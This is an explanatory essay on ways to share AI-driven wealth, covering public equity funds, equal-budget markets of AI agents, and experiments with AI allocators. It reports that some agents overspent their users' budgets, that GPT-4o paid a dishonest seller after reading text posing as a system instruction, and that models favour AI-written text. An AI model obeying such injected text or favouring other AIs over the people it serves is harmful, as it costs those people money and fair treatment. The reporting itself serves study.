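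Alaskan politicians have a strong reason to cut the dividend. The state has no income tax or general sales tax, so when oil revenue falls they must reduce services, introduce a tax or shrink the dividend. Shrinking the dividend is easiest, but it takes the largest share of income from poor families. If the dividend falls by $1,000 a person, a family of four earning $40,000 loses a tenth of its income, while one earning $400,000 loses 1%. Congress would face the same choice on a larger scale if wages shrank, because taxes on pay bring in most federal revenue.

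In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested the standard worry that such payments make people work less. They compared Alaska's employment from 1982 on with that of a weighted mix of other states that had matched it before then. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of Alaskans with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. Their explanation is that some people cut their hours, but people also spend the dividend, which leads shops and restaurants to hire more workers.

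The finding is reassuring about payments of one or two thousand dollars, but it is weaker evidence about $15,000, which some people could live on without a job. If AI did most of the work, though, it would hardly matter that people worked less. The more relevant lesson from Alaska is that a popular payment was still easy to cut in half after 34 years.

### How Norway's fund works

Norway's government puts all its net income from oil and gas into a fund that now holds about $2.2 trillion. Parliament moves money from the fund into the national budget instead of paying it directly to citizens. This money covers about a quarter of government spending, including pensions and hospitals. Hill and Menke note that the fund's investments now add more to the budget than oil does.

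Under a guideline from 2001, the government's spending from the fund should average no more than the fund's expected return after inflation over good and bad years. The government set this expected return at 4% of the fund and lowered it to 3% in 2017. The guideline is not in the constitution, so parliament could drop it with a simple majority. Spending went above 3% during the pandemic and came back down afterwards. The main parties have supported the rule for 25 years, probably in large part because Norway had strong institutions before it found oil.

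Norway's fund is worth about $390,000 per Norwegian, and 3% of that is nearly $12,000 a year. Sanders's fund would start at about $20,000 per American, which could add to people's incomes but would not give them enough to live on.

The two funds would also differ in what they own. Norway's fund buys only foreign assets. It owns around 1.5% of the shares of the world's listed companies, and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any one of them. If the oil industry failed, most of the fund's investments would be unaffected. The Sanders fund would hold half of every large AI company, so it would do badly if the AI industry did.

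There is still a good argument for concentrating the fund on AI. People would need the fund most if AI replaced their wages, and AI companies would then probably be worth a great deal. If AI disappointed, the shares would fall but people would still have their jobs. AI shares therefore insure people against losing their wages in a way that shares in all the world's companies would not. This insurance could fail, because AI companies might replace most workers without becoming very profitable. Competition could pass the gains on to their customers, or to the owners of land and electricity, whom the tax would not reach. A fund that sold some of its AI shares and bought a little of everything would protect people in more of these cases.

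Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects to the comparison with Norway and Alaska because their governments saved income from resources they already owned or controlled, whereas AI companies belong to their shareholders (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). The bill treats AI as a public resource too, because companies trained it on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. That is a reasonable argument for making AI developers pay something, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be half, or why a company that makes robots or server racks should pay it. The argument for taxing capital once wages shrink covers those companies better, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the training data. Either way, the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the tax as unconstitutional.

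### Profiting from the companies it regulates

The US government writes the rules for AI companies, investigates them and buys from them. If it also owned half of them, a strict rule would cost it money. If a safety law cut the value of AI companies by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. Voters would then have a reason to oppose the law too. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, told Reuters that a government with a stake becomes "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off", according to The Financial Express.

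The government already has a financial interest in these companies because it takes 21% of their profits in tax. Owning half of what remained would raise its share to about 60%, which would greatly increase an existing conflict of interest. The bill tries to limit this conflict by keeping the commission separate from the agencies that regulate AI, making public safety one of its goals, and barring the fund from bailing out an AI company that was going bankrupt. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, add that the critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Board seats might give the public more protection than a regulator could, since a director can ask to see a model's test results before its release.

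This protection would last only as long as the commissioners wanted it, and they change every five years. A later group might care more about the size of the cheques. A stake without board seats, like the one in Intel, would keep politicians off the boards but leave the financial incentive in place. Owning 5% of each company instead of half would reduce both the conflict of interest and the payments.

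The fund could also weaken competition. An owner with a half stake in each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business would lose from a price war among them. The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but this ban gives it no reason to want low prices. The American Action Forum, another free-market group, expects government stakes to protect the leading companies from newcomers.

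### When share prices fall

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value between 6 October and 20 November (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Anthropic joined the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and ended its first day worth $1.76 trillion. It fell 8.5% the next day, according to The National's *Anthropic's post-IPO slide shows hype not enough to ease AI investor fears* (2026). A public fund that owned half of Anthropic would have lost about $75 billion that day.

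Sanders told the Associated Press that "we're not going to lose any money" if the AI bubble bursts. This is true of the Treasury, which would have paid nothing for the shares, but families that had come to rely on the payment could lose income. If the whole fund fell as far as Nvidia did and stayed there, the payment would drop from $1,000 to about $525 within roughly a year, because the bill bases it on the fund's average value over a single year. It would be easy to switch to a five-year average, as Alaska uses, and the payment would then fall by about $95 a year for five years. It would still end up at about $525 if the fund didn't recover.

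### Companies that leave

Critics of the bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies abroad, but existing companies would find it difficult to move. If a foreign firm took over an American AI company, the US would still treat the combined company as American if the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States along with a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. Neither test would apply to a group with substantial business in its new home country, which some of the largest companies might be able to build up.

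New companies are a bigger problem, because the tax would apply permanently to every firm that passed $200 million in AI sales. An investor who would have made $100 million from a successful start-up would make about $50 million. She could back a company in Toronto or Singapore instead, and the rules against moving would not apply to it because it was never American. Some investors, but not all, would accept the lower return to be near American engineers, customers and data centres. A tax that took half of each existing company and left later ones alone would do less damage if investors believed that Congress would never repeat it. They probably wouldn't believe that, and the fund would get no shares in companies that came to dominate later.

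### People in other countries

The Sanders fund would make payments only to people in the United States, about 4% of the world's population. By the bill's own reasoning, contributors in other countries have as good a claim, since the books, songs and conversations that went into AI came from all over the world. Dividing $350 billion a year among everyone on Earth would give each person about $42 a year.

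Other governments can buy shares in American AI companies, as Norway does, but they need savings to do it. To pay each of India's 1.45 billion people $1,000 a year at a 5% payout, India would need a fund of $29 trillion, about seven times its annual GDP. Even $50 a year would take a fund of about $1.5 trillion. Countries could also tax what AI companies sell within their borders. A large market like India has some bargaining power, but a small, poor country has much less. If AI also ended the catch-up growth that such countries have relied on, their people would depend on foreign aid, or on the owners of AI choosing to share.

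## A market of AI agents with equal budgets

A public fund would give people a share of AI companies' profits, but little say in what the AI systems work on. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest another way to share, in which every person's AI agent would get the same budget in a special currency and use it to bid for computing time and other shared resources.

### Planned and spontaneous agent economies

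Tomašev and colleagues call the secondary economy a "sandbox economy" and classify such economies by origin and by permeability. A sandbox is intentional if someone designed it and spontaneous if it grew out of people's everyday use of agents. Either kind can be permeable or mostly closed. For example:

| | Permeable | Mostly closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | A city's delivery robots bid for road space in a currency that people can change into dollars | A university tests agents on its own power grid with play money |
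| **Spontaneous** | Shopping agents spend ordinary dollars in ordinary shops | Agents sell each other data for tokens that no shop accepts |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, by default, a large, permeable agent economy will arise spontaneously, because companies are releasing agents as fast as they can and new technical standards let agents from different makers deal with one another. Agents that already book travel with ordinary payment cards fit this forecast. They concede that "sandbox" hardly describes such an economy, since the agents would be taking part in the existing one, but they keep the word as a reminder that people could design something else.

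Their main worry about the spontaneous version is inequality. A rich person can buy a more capable agent with more computing power and better data. That agent gets better deals, and the gains pay for an even better agent. Agents can also trade far more often than people. An agent that made 1% on each trade and reinvested it would double its user's money in 70 trades. It might make that many trades in an afternoon, while a person might take years.

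### Dworkin's auction

The proposal for equal budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked in 1981 what it would mean for a society to devote equal resources to each member's life. He imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island who each get the same number of clam shells and use them to bid for everything on the island.

Dworkin considers the result fair if it passes the "envy test", meaning that nobody would swap their bundle of goods for anyone else's. In *Dworkin on equality* (Pomona College, 2014), his lecture notes on the article, Michael Green explains that the test isn't about the emotion of envy. It also doesn't require equal quantities. Someone with unusual tastes will get more of what they want than someone who wants what everyone wants.

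An auction with equal budgets passes the test under two conditions. Everyone must face the same prices $p$, and everyone must choose the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Write $B$ for the budget, $x_i$ for person $i$'s bundle and $u_i$ for how much $i$ values a bundle. Then

$$p \cdot x_j \le B \quad\Rightarrow\quad u_i(x_i) \ge u_i(x_j)$$

In words, person $j$ had only $B$ to spend, so $i$ could have bought $j$'s bundle and chose something else.

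Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which agents would bid for computing power, access to private datasets, priority in a queue and specialised tools. The agents themselves would not be auctioned, and they might need their users' approval for large bids. The organisers could issue new credits periodically so that people could change their priorities. The Quota Marketplace system already uses internal credits and changing prices to divide computing power for AI training among teams, according to *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation* (2026).

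### Two users with 100 credits each

Suppose Mara models the climate and Jonas develops drugs. Their agents have 100 credits each to spend in a market that sells 10 hours of computing and 10 slots in a robotic laboratory. Mara values each hour at 3 and each slot at 1, while Jonas values each hour at 1 and each slot at 3.

At a price of 10 credits for either good, Mara's agent buys all the hours and Jonas's buys all the slots. Each user values their own bundle at 30 and the other's at 10, so neither envies the other. Giving each of them five hours and five slots would also pass the envy test, because their bundles would be identical, but each bundle would be worth only 20 to its owner. The envy test therefore doesn't rule out wasteful divisions like this one, which the auction avoids.

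Suppose the sellers haggle with each agent separately. Mara's agent discovers that nobody else wants the hours and gets all ten for 60 credits. It spends its other 40 on four slots. Jonas's agent reveals that it has 100 credits and ends up paying all 100 for the remaining six slots. Mara's bundle is worth 34 to her, and Jonas's is worth 18 to him. Hers would be worth 22 to him, so he envies her even though they had equal budgets.

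The test would miss a smaller loss. If Mara's agent had got three slots instead of four, Jonas would value his own bundle at 21 and hers at only 19. He would have lost almost a third of his slots to a better bargainer without envying her.

Banning haggling wouldn't be enough to protect Jonas, because his agent could still bid badly. If the auction closed at 3⅓ credits an hour and 16⅔ credits a slot, the same two lopsided bundles would cost 100 credits each. Jonas's agent could have bought what Mara's did but failed to notice. A class at Pomona College found that Dworkin's auction is open to strategic bidding, in which bidders hide what they are willing to pay. A more capable agent would presumably be better at this too.

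### What a weaker agent costs

Nobody has yet tried Dworkin's auction with AI agents on a large scale, so the evidence on unequal agents comes from experiments in bargaining and shopping.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine AI models haggle over real products: electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer's agent knew the list price and its user's budget. The seller's agent knew the list price and the wholesale cost, which another AI model had estimated. They had up to 30 rounds to agree. To measure the cost of a weak agent, Zhu and colleagues took 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing of models they compared, and set the results against those of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, bargaining with itself:

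| Weak model, facing DeepSeek-R1 | Pays more as buyer | Takes in less as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 7% |

A weak agent costs a seller much more than it costs a buyer. The percentages in the table are shares of the price, so the seller would lose a larger share of the profit. A dealer who pays $80 for something that sells for $100 loses 70% of the profit if the price falls by 14%. In an auction of computing time most people would be buyers, but people who lived by selling their work or their land would lose more from having a weak agent.

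Some agents also ignored instructions to stay within their user's budget. Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about 12% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in under 2%, and the problem was worst when the budget was low. A payment system that blocks overspending would easily prevent this. Agents with more money also bargained less, which would be harder to correct. The average discount shrank by nearly 9% of the list price between the tightest and the loosest budgets.

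The gap between models is the important finding here. These models are now old, and few people would still have to rely on one as weak as GPT-3.5, but Anthropic's staff experiment also found a gap between two much newer models.

### Anthropic's staff marketplace

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded people's real belongings on equal budgets. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent traded for each of them on the office chat system without checking with them again. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. People exchanged goods based on only one run, an Opus-only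 run in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike went to the same colleague for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus also closed about two more deals per person than Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the price figures could overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because some of the difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

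The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Before they knew which model had represented them, participants ranked the bundles they got in each run. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku one, a split that chance could easily produce. They also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Perhaps a few dollars on second-hand goods didn't matter to them. But any scheme that relied on users to complain would have a problem, because people rarely see what a better agent would have got them.

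Equal agents might not be enough to make outcomes equal either. Asking Claude to bargain aggressively had no clear effect, but Anthropic notes a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompts and backgrounds did change results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that outcomes still vary substantially with the person behind the agent.

### Microsoft's simulated market

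Even without haggling, agents have to choose well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all of the customer's requirements. If a customer asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, the meal was treated as worthless.

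When a perfect search engine gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search they did worse, though the leading models still beat an agent that always picked the cheapest matching menu. Returning 100 businesses instead of three reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

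Most agents contacted only a few businesses. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. A business therefore gained more by replying quickly than by charging less. Some models were also easy to cheat. In some tests, GPT-4o sent all its payments to the dishonest business after reading text that posed as a system instruction, but such text had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

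An agent that takes the first acceptable offer isn't buying the best bundle its credits can get, so the argument for the auction's fairness fails. The auction's designers could fix this fault by collecting every bid before settling any. The agents' trouble with long lists would be harder to fix, because an auction of all the resources in a region would have a very long list.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews two remedies for unequal agents: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials could, however, confine people with weak agents to a market with poor offers. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than the kinds people already live with. Today a family that buys a home once a decade may bargain against someone who sells homes every week. Shahidi, Rusak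 and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, think that agents could give every user the bargaining power of a frequent trader. A mediocre agent might then leave the family better off than it is now, even if richer families gained more.

### Who fills the pool and issues the credits

Dworkin's castaways could auction everything because nobody owned the island. Data centres and laboratories have owners, and an auction among agents gives those owners no reason to hand anything over. A government would have to buy capacity with taxes or require companies to set some aside. AI-related investment in the United States is nearly $600 billion this year. If a tenth of what it buys went into a common pool, each American's equal share would be worth about $175.

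The pool could be worth far more in an AI-run economy. In Restrepo's model, compute can eventually do any kind of work, so a lasting claim on enough of it would be like having another earner in the family. But to buy food, a person would have to use the compute to make something that others would buy, or sell the credits.

*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) defines an artificial currency as credits that have no value outside the system and that nobody can exchange, save or transfer. Budgets stay equal because a rich person can't buy more credits. Tomašev and colleagues want more flexibility. In one of their examples, two agents compete for the same holiday flat, and one gives way in return for credits that it can spend on something its user cares about more. Both users gain, but once people can trade and save credits, some will build up far more than others.

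Bad luck would undo equality too. A seriously ill person might need a hundred times as much computing for medical care as an equal budget could buy. Dworkin's answer was compulsory insurance, with premiums collected as taxes. The state would pay people with a disability, for example, the amount an average person would have insured themselves for. Green doubts that this would always satisfy the envy test, because some people with a disability would still prefer the resources of people without it.

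The issuer of the credits could also cheat. If it created 200 for itself on top of Mara's and Jonas's 200, it could buy half of everything on sale. Citizens' groups, companies and public authorities have issued local currencies, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that communities could issue agent currencies tied to shared computing power. They recommend tamper-proof public records, where everyone could see the extra credits. Stopping the issuer would still take a court or a regulator with power over it.

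### People without agents

An auction counts only the wishes of people whose agents take part. Tomašev and colleagues admit that it would need extra rules for people who have no agent or don't want one. The rule for lotteries in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* shows what such an extra rule could look like. It gives buyer $i$ a chance of winning item $j$ equal to

$$\frac{h_j/n + b_{ij}}{h_j + \sum_k b_{kj}}$$

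where $b_{ij}$ is the number of credits that $i$ bids, $n$ is the number of buyers, and $h_j$ is a "seed" of credits that the organisers add and divide equally among the buyers. Suppose three people want one laboratory slot and the seed is 30. If two bid 60 and 40 credits and the third bids nothing, their chances are 54%, 38% and 8%. The larger the seed, the better the chances of someone who never bids, but the less the bids say about who needs the slot most.

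A lottery also helps with goods that the organisers can't split. If two people want the same slot, giving it to either one fails the envy test unless the other gets some compensation. A lottery at least gives them equal chances if they bid the same.

The organisers would have to know that each account belongs to a different person, or someone could open a thousand accounts and collect a thousand budgets. Tomašev and colleagues discuss "proof of personhood", such as an iris scan or other people vouching for the account holder. Someone who refused the scan, or had nobody to vouch for them, could lose their claim on the pool.

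### How a crash could spread

A free public agent would narrow the gap in bargaining skill, but if everyone used it, their agents would make the same mistakes at the same time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) treats this as the main danger when many interacting agents run on one underlying model. Separating groups of agents and using different models would slow the spread of a fault, but neither would remove the weaknesses the agents still shared.

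A market of AI agents can become unstable without an attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a seller who cuts a price slightly. A huge number of shopping agents switch to that seller at once, the seller reacts, and the agents all respond in turn. The flash crash of 2010 briefly wiped about $1 trillion off share values. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), 400 AI agents whose model sells when prices fall would deepen a crash of that size from a 9.2% fall to a 17.3% fall.

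The damage would reach people when they exchange credits for money. Suppose a bakery takes 30% of its payments in credits and changes them into dollars to pay its staff. If agents dump their credits and the price halves, the bakery loses 15% of its income, even though it sells as much bread as before. Families that sell spare credits to buy food would get half as much money for them.

Banks and stock exchanges have safeguards against crashes, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that these focus on human failures rather than failures that arise between agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose layers of protection in which automated overseers would watch the market and could freeze suspicious accounts within moments, while human experts would decide the hardest cases. They also propose separate currencies for separate communities, to keep one failure from spreading to all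 of them. In a follow-up, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call for agent markets that are closed or only partly open to the human economy.

Limits on exchange would protect the bakery but hurt people who depend on credits for food. A government could promise to buy a fixed number of credits from each person every month at a fixed price. It would need tax revenue to do so, and for anyone living on the money, the credits would work much like an ordinary public transfer.

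## Experiments in which an AI divides money among people

In an auction with equal budgets, each person's agent bids for a share of the common resources. An AI could instead set the shares. Researchers have tried this in online games played for small sums of real money. In the best-known game, they trained the AI to win the players' votes.

### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues put people from the UK and the US into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players chose how many coins to pay into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the four.

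Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and pays in 5, while the others have 2 each and pay in everything. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. The three rules that the researchers chose as the AI's rivals would divide it like this:

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
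| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under equal division, a player who pays in a coin gets back only 0.4 coins, and in the experiment payments fell over the ten rounds. The libertarian rule makes paying in worthwhile for everyone, but it keeps the rich player rich. The liberal egalitarian rule favours the poorer players, who soon learned to pay in more, but the rich player in the example pays in 5 coins and gets back 2.5. Real players in that position didn't raise their payments.

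To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues first used about 4,000 records from pilot games to train neural networks that imitated human players. Each network predicted how much a player would pay in next, given what everyone had paid and received so far. The researchers also needed to predict votes. In the pilots, the best predictor was a player's total payout divided by the coins that player started with. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are these ratios under two rules, the chance of a vote for rule A was

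$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(r_A - r_B)}}$$

For a player who starts with 2 coins, an extra payout of 2 coins raises the ratio of payout to starting coins by 1, and the chance of winning that player's vote rises from 50% to 80%. For a player who starts with 10 coins, the same payout raises the chance only to 57%. Poor players' votes therefore take fewer coins to win, but the rich player supplies most of the money.

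Another network then learned a rule by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The score was the number of votes it won from the imitation players. The researchers tested the rule on new people, added the data to the imitation players' training, and repeated the process.

In the final test, each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. A rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting insincerely. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small, and it disappeared in games where the poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins each. The AI's rule got 47.4% of votes in those games, a statistical tie.

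The learned rule was close to liberal egalitarian, but it gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Voters seem to have liked that it both helped poorer players and penalized free riders.

Koster and colleagues also trained a version on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. It paid nearly everything to the three poorer players. With real people, the rich player soon stopped paying in and everyone got less. In a vote, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on human data.

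The AI's rule also beat human referees, with 62.4% of 244 new players preferring it. The referees were 61 experienced players who got about an hour's practice at dividing the fund and £2 for each vote they won. They were reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they under-rewarded poorer players who had paid in most of what they had. This comparison used only one set of starting amounts, and the AI had trained on far more games than any referee had. The players didn't know whether a person or an AI was dividing their money.

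In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people, in representative samples from the UK and the US, to judge how a person or that person's AI model had behaved in money-splitting games. People rated splits as less appropriate when the AI had made them, although they still favoured an equal split in both cases. They also found it more acceptable to reject an AI's offer than a person's. They didn't object to an AI rejecting unfair offers, so they may be more willing to let an AI enforce fair splits than decide the splits itself.

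### Tax rates learned in a simulation

The AI in Koster's game shared out what people had chosen to pay in, whereas the AI planner in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) could tax, though only in a simulated economy. Either four or ten AI workers gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for coins. Skilled builders earned more per house, so they learned to buy materials from the others. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner set a tax rate for each income bracket, and the workers received equal shares of the revenue.

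In one version, the planner's goal was to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Suppose one tax gives a productivity of 100 and an equality score of 0.5, and another gives a productivity of 80 and an equality score of 0.7. The products are 50 and 56, so the planner would choose the second tax.

The workers and the planner were learning at the same time, which made training unstable. Workers who faced high taxes too early could learn that work was never worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers first without taxes, then under random taxes, and only then let the planner start to learn.

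With four workers, the planner's taxes scored 12% higher than taxes set by a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, and with ten workers they scored 8.6% higher. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder made that worker buy less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less too.

The workers also learned to lower their tax bills by moving income between years. If the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 60. Despite this, the learned taxes did better than the others.

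The advantage of AI-designed taxes seems to shrink with real people. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported that its tax balanced equality and productivity 16% better than the Saez formula and other baselines in simulation. When the researchers tried an AI-designed tax on paid participants, it did only about as well as the Saez tax on that measure.

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), some of the people behind both projects, point out in their review *Deep mechanism design* that the AI's marginal tax rates were above 50% at all income levels and reached 80% for people on lower incomes. They doubt that voters would accept this. These rates are less harsh than they sound, because everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Someone who earns 10 coins, pays 8 in tax and receives 30 back ends up with 32. But that person has little reason to work, because they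 keep only 2 of the 10 coins they earned.

In an AI-run economy, the planner would have to tax capital instead of wages. The main difficulty with such a tax is that owners can move their property to another country. The simulated workers couldn't do this, so the experiment provides no evidence about that problem.

### Keeping a common resource alive

Players in the Democratic AI game got new coins every round, so a bad rule did no permanent damage. Many real resources, such as fisheries, can run out. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the shared resource can run out too. An allocator starts with a pool of 200 units and hands out some or all of it to four players. Each player decides how much to return and keeps the rest. The returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200. If the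 pool reaches zero, the game ends.

If the allocator gives 50 to each player, they can keep the pool full by each returning 71% (1 divided by 1.4). Each then keeps about 14 a round, or 571 over the 40 rounds. If all four keep everything in the first round, they get 50 each and nothing afterwards. But if one player returns nothing while the others return 71%, that player gets 50 at once and the next equal share is still 37.5.

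This time the AI's score was the total amount that players kept, with no voting. The researchers again trained it on networks that imitated people, then tested it against simple rules, with 40 groups of real players for each rule. When the allocator always gave equal shares, only 5% of games ended with all four players still receiving a share. When it gave shares in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players. Anyone who returned nothing in one round got nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and were excluded for the rest of the game.

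Under the AI, 65% of games survived, and 55% of those had all four players at the end. Players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The AI usually cut off a player who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to bring them back. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full.

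Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that copied this pattern. If $R$ is the pool and $c_i$ is what player $i$ returned in the last round, player $i$ receives

$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

When the pool is full, the weight on equal sharing, $w$, is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. The weight falls to 32% at 190 units and 10% at 180, where the rule is almost purely proportional. With real players, the simple rule led to about the same total kept as the AI did, and to more equal earnings. After more training, the AI produced a larger total than the simple rule, but earnings were again less equal under the AI.

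Players preferred the simple rule to the AI that maximised their total earnings. They thought the rule was fairer and easier to understand, and they would rather have played under it again. The comparison wasn't quite fair, since the researchers described the simple rule in detail but told players only that the AI aimed to make them all as much money as possible. The AI was most useful as a source of ideas for a rule that a person could write down and a legislature could debate.

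### How language models split money

These allocators were specialised networks that took in only numbers. A company or government that wanted an allocator today might well use a language model. The usual test of how a language model divides money is the dictator game, in which one player gets a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. People give away about 28% on average.

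Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave the game to eight models and collected up to 100 answers from each model for every variation. Most models usually split the money equally and otherwise tended to give away more than half, although a small Qwen model was more selfish. The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, could change the result. DeepSeek's own long system prompt made several models more generous, while Claude's had little effect. Google's Gemini gave away much more when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

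Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that a small Llama model gave away 46.4% of the money with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish. They then compared the model's internal activity under the two descriptions and found the features that differed most. With a neutral prompt, pushing these features directly one way moved the split towards equality, and pushing them the other way moved it towards giving nothing. The same change worked in other games. In one where the model could invest money with a partner who might return some of it, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% when they pushed the features one way and fell to 2.8% when they pushed them the other way.

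Whoever runs the model therefore decides how generous it is to recipients. Someone who read the prompt could spot the word "selfish" but would not see a change to the model's internals. Recipients would need some way to audit the model, or at least a published rule to check its payments against.

The dictator game is also an odd test of how an AI would divide money among people. Einwiller and colleagues asked each model to split money between itself and a person, but a model has no use for $10, so an equal split may just be a safe answer. An equal split may be wrong when a model has to divide a budget between a sick pensioner and a family with three children.

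### Would an AI allocator favour other AIs?

Allocators that read applications may be influenced by who wrote them. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write new descriptions of the same items. They then asked models to choose between the two versions, for example by recommending one of two products. Each pair appeared in both orders. Human readers made the same choices without knowing who had written what. When GPT-4 was the AI writer, readers chose its version this often:

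| Items | Language models | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The experiment used human readers to test whether the AI versions were simply better. For products, the gap is large enough to make that explanation unconvincing, unless people are poor judges of product descriptions. But the human comparison relies on only 13 research assistants, with six for each type of item. When GPT-3.5 wrote the AI versions, the gap for films disappeared. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might behave differently.

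A published letter, a reply and a re-analysis have since addressed the finding. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) recomputed the results from 21,828 individual choices and confirmed the main finding. He also tested whether models preferred their own writing to other models' writing. The estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and a preference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. This fits a caution in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) that a model which rates its own writing highly may simply like the style.

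Żatuchin also found a strong bias towards choosing by position. One model picked the second text nine times out of ten in some tests. Every pair appeared in both orders, so this bias pulls the results towards 50% and could hide a preference but not create one. If a real allocator read each pair of applications only once, their order could decide who got the money.

If an allocator choosing between two equally needy applicants behaved as the models did with products, it would choose the one who used an AI to write the form 89 times out of 100. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of access to a good AI writer a "gate tax". Free chatbots have made this cost small for most people, but anyone who can't or won't use one is still at a large disadvantage. Since the models tend to favor similar writing, the same AI-written text should at least work with most of them.

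Laurito and colleagues also consider a more speculative future in which AI agents trade on their own account and gradually stop dealing with people because they prefer each other's offers. A secondary economy could then separate for a reason unrelated to card fees.

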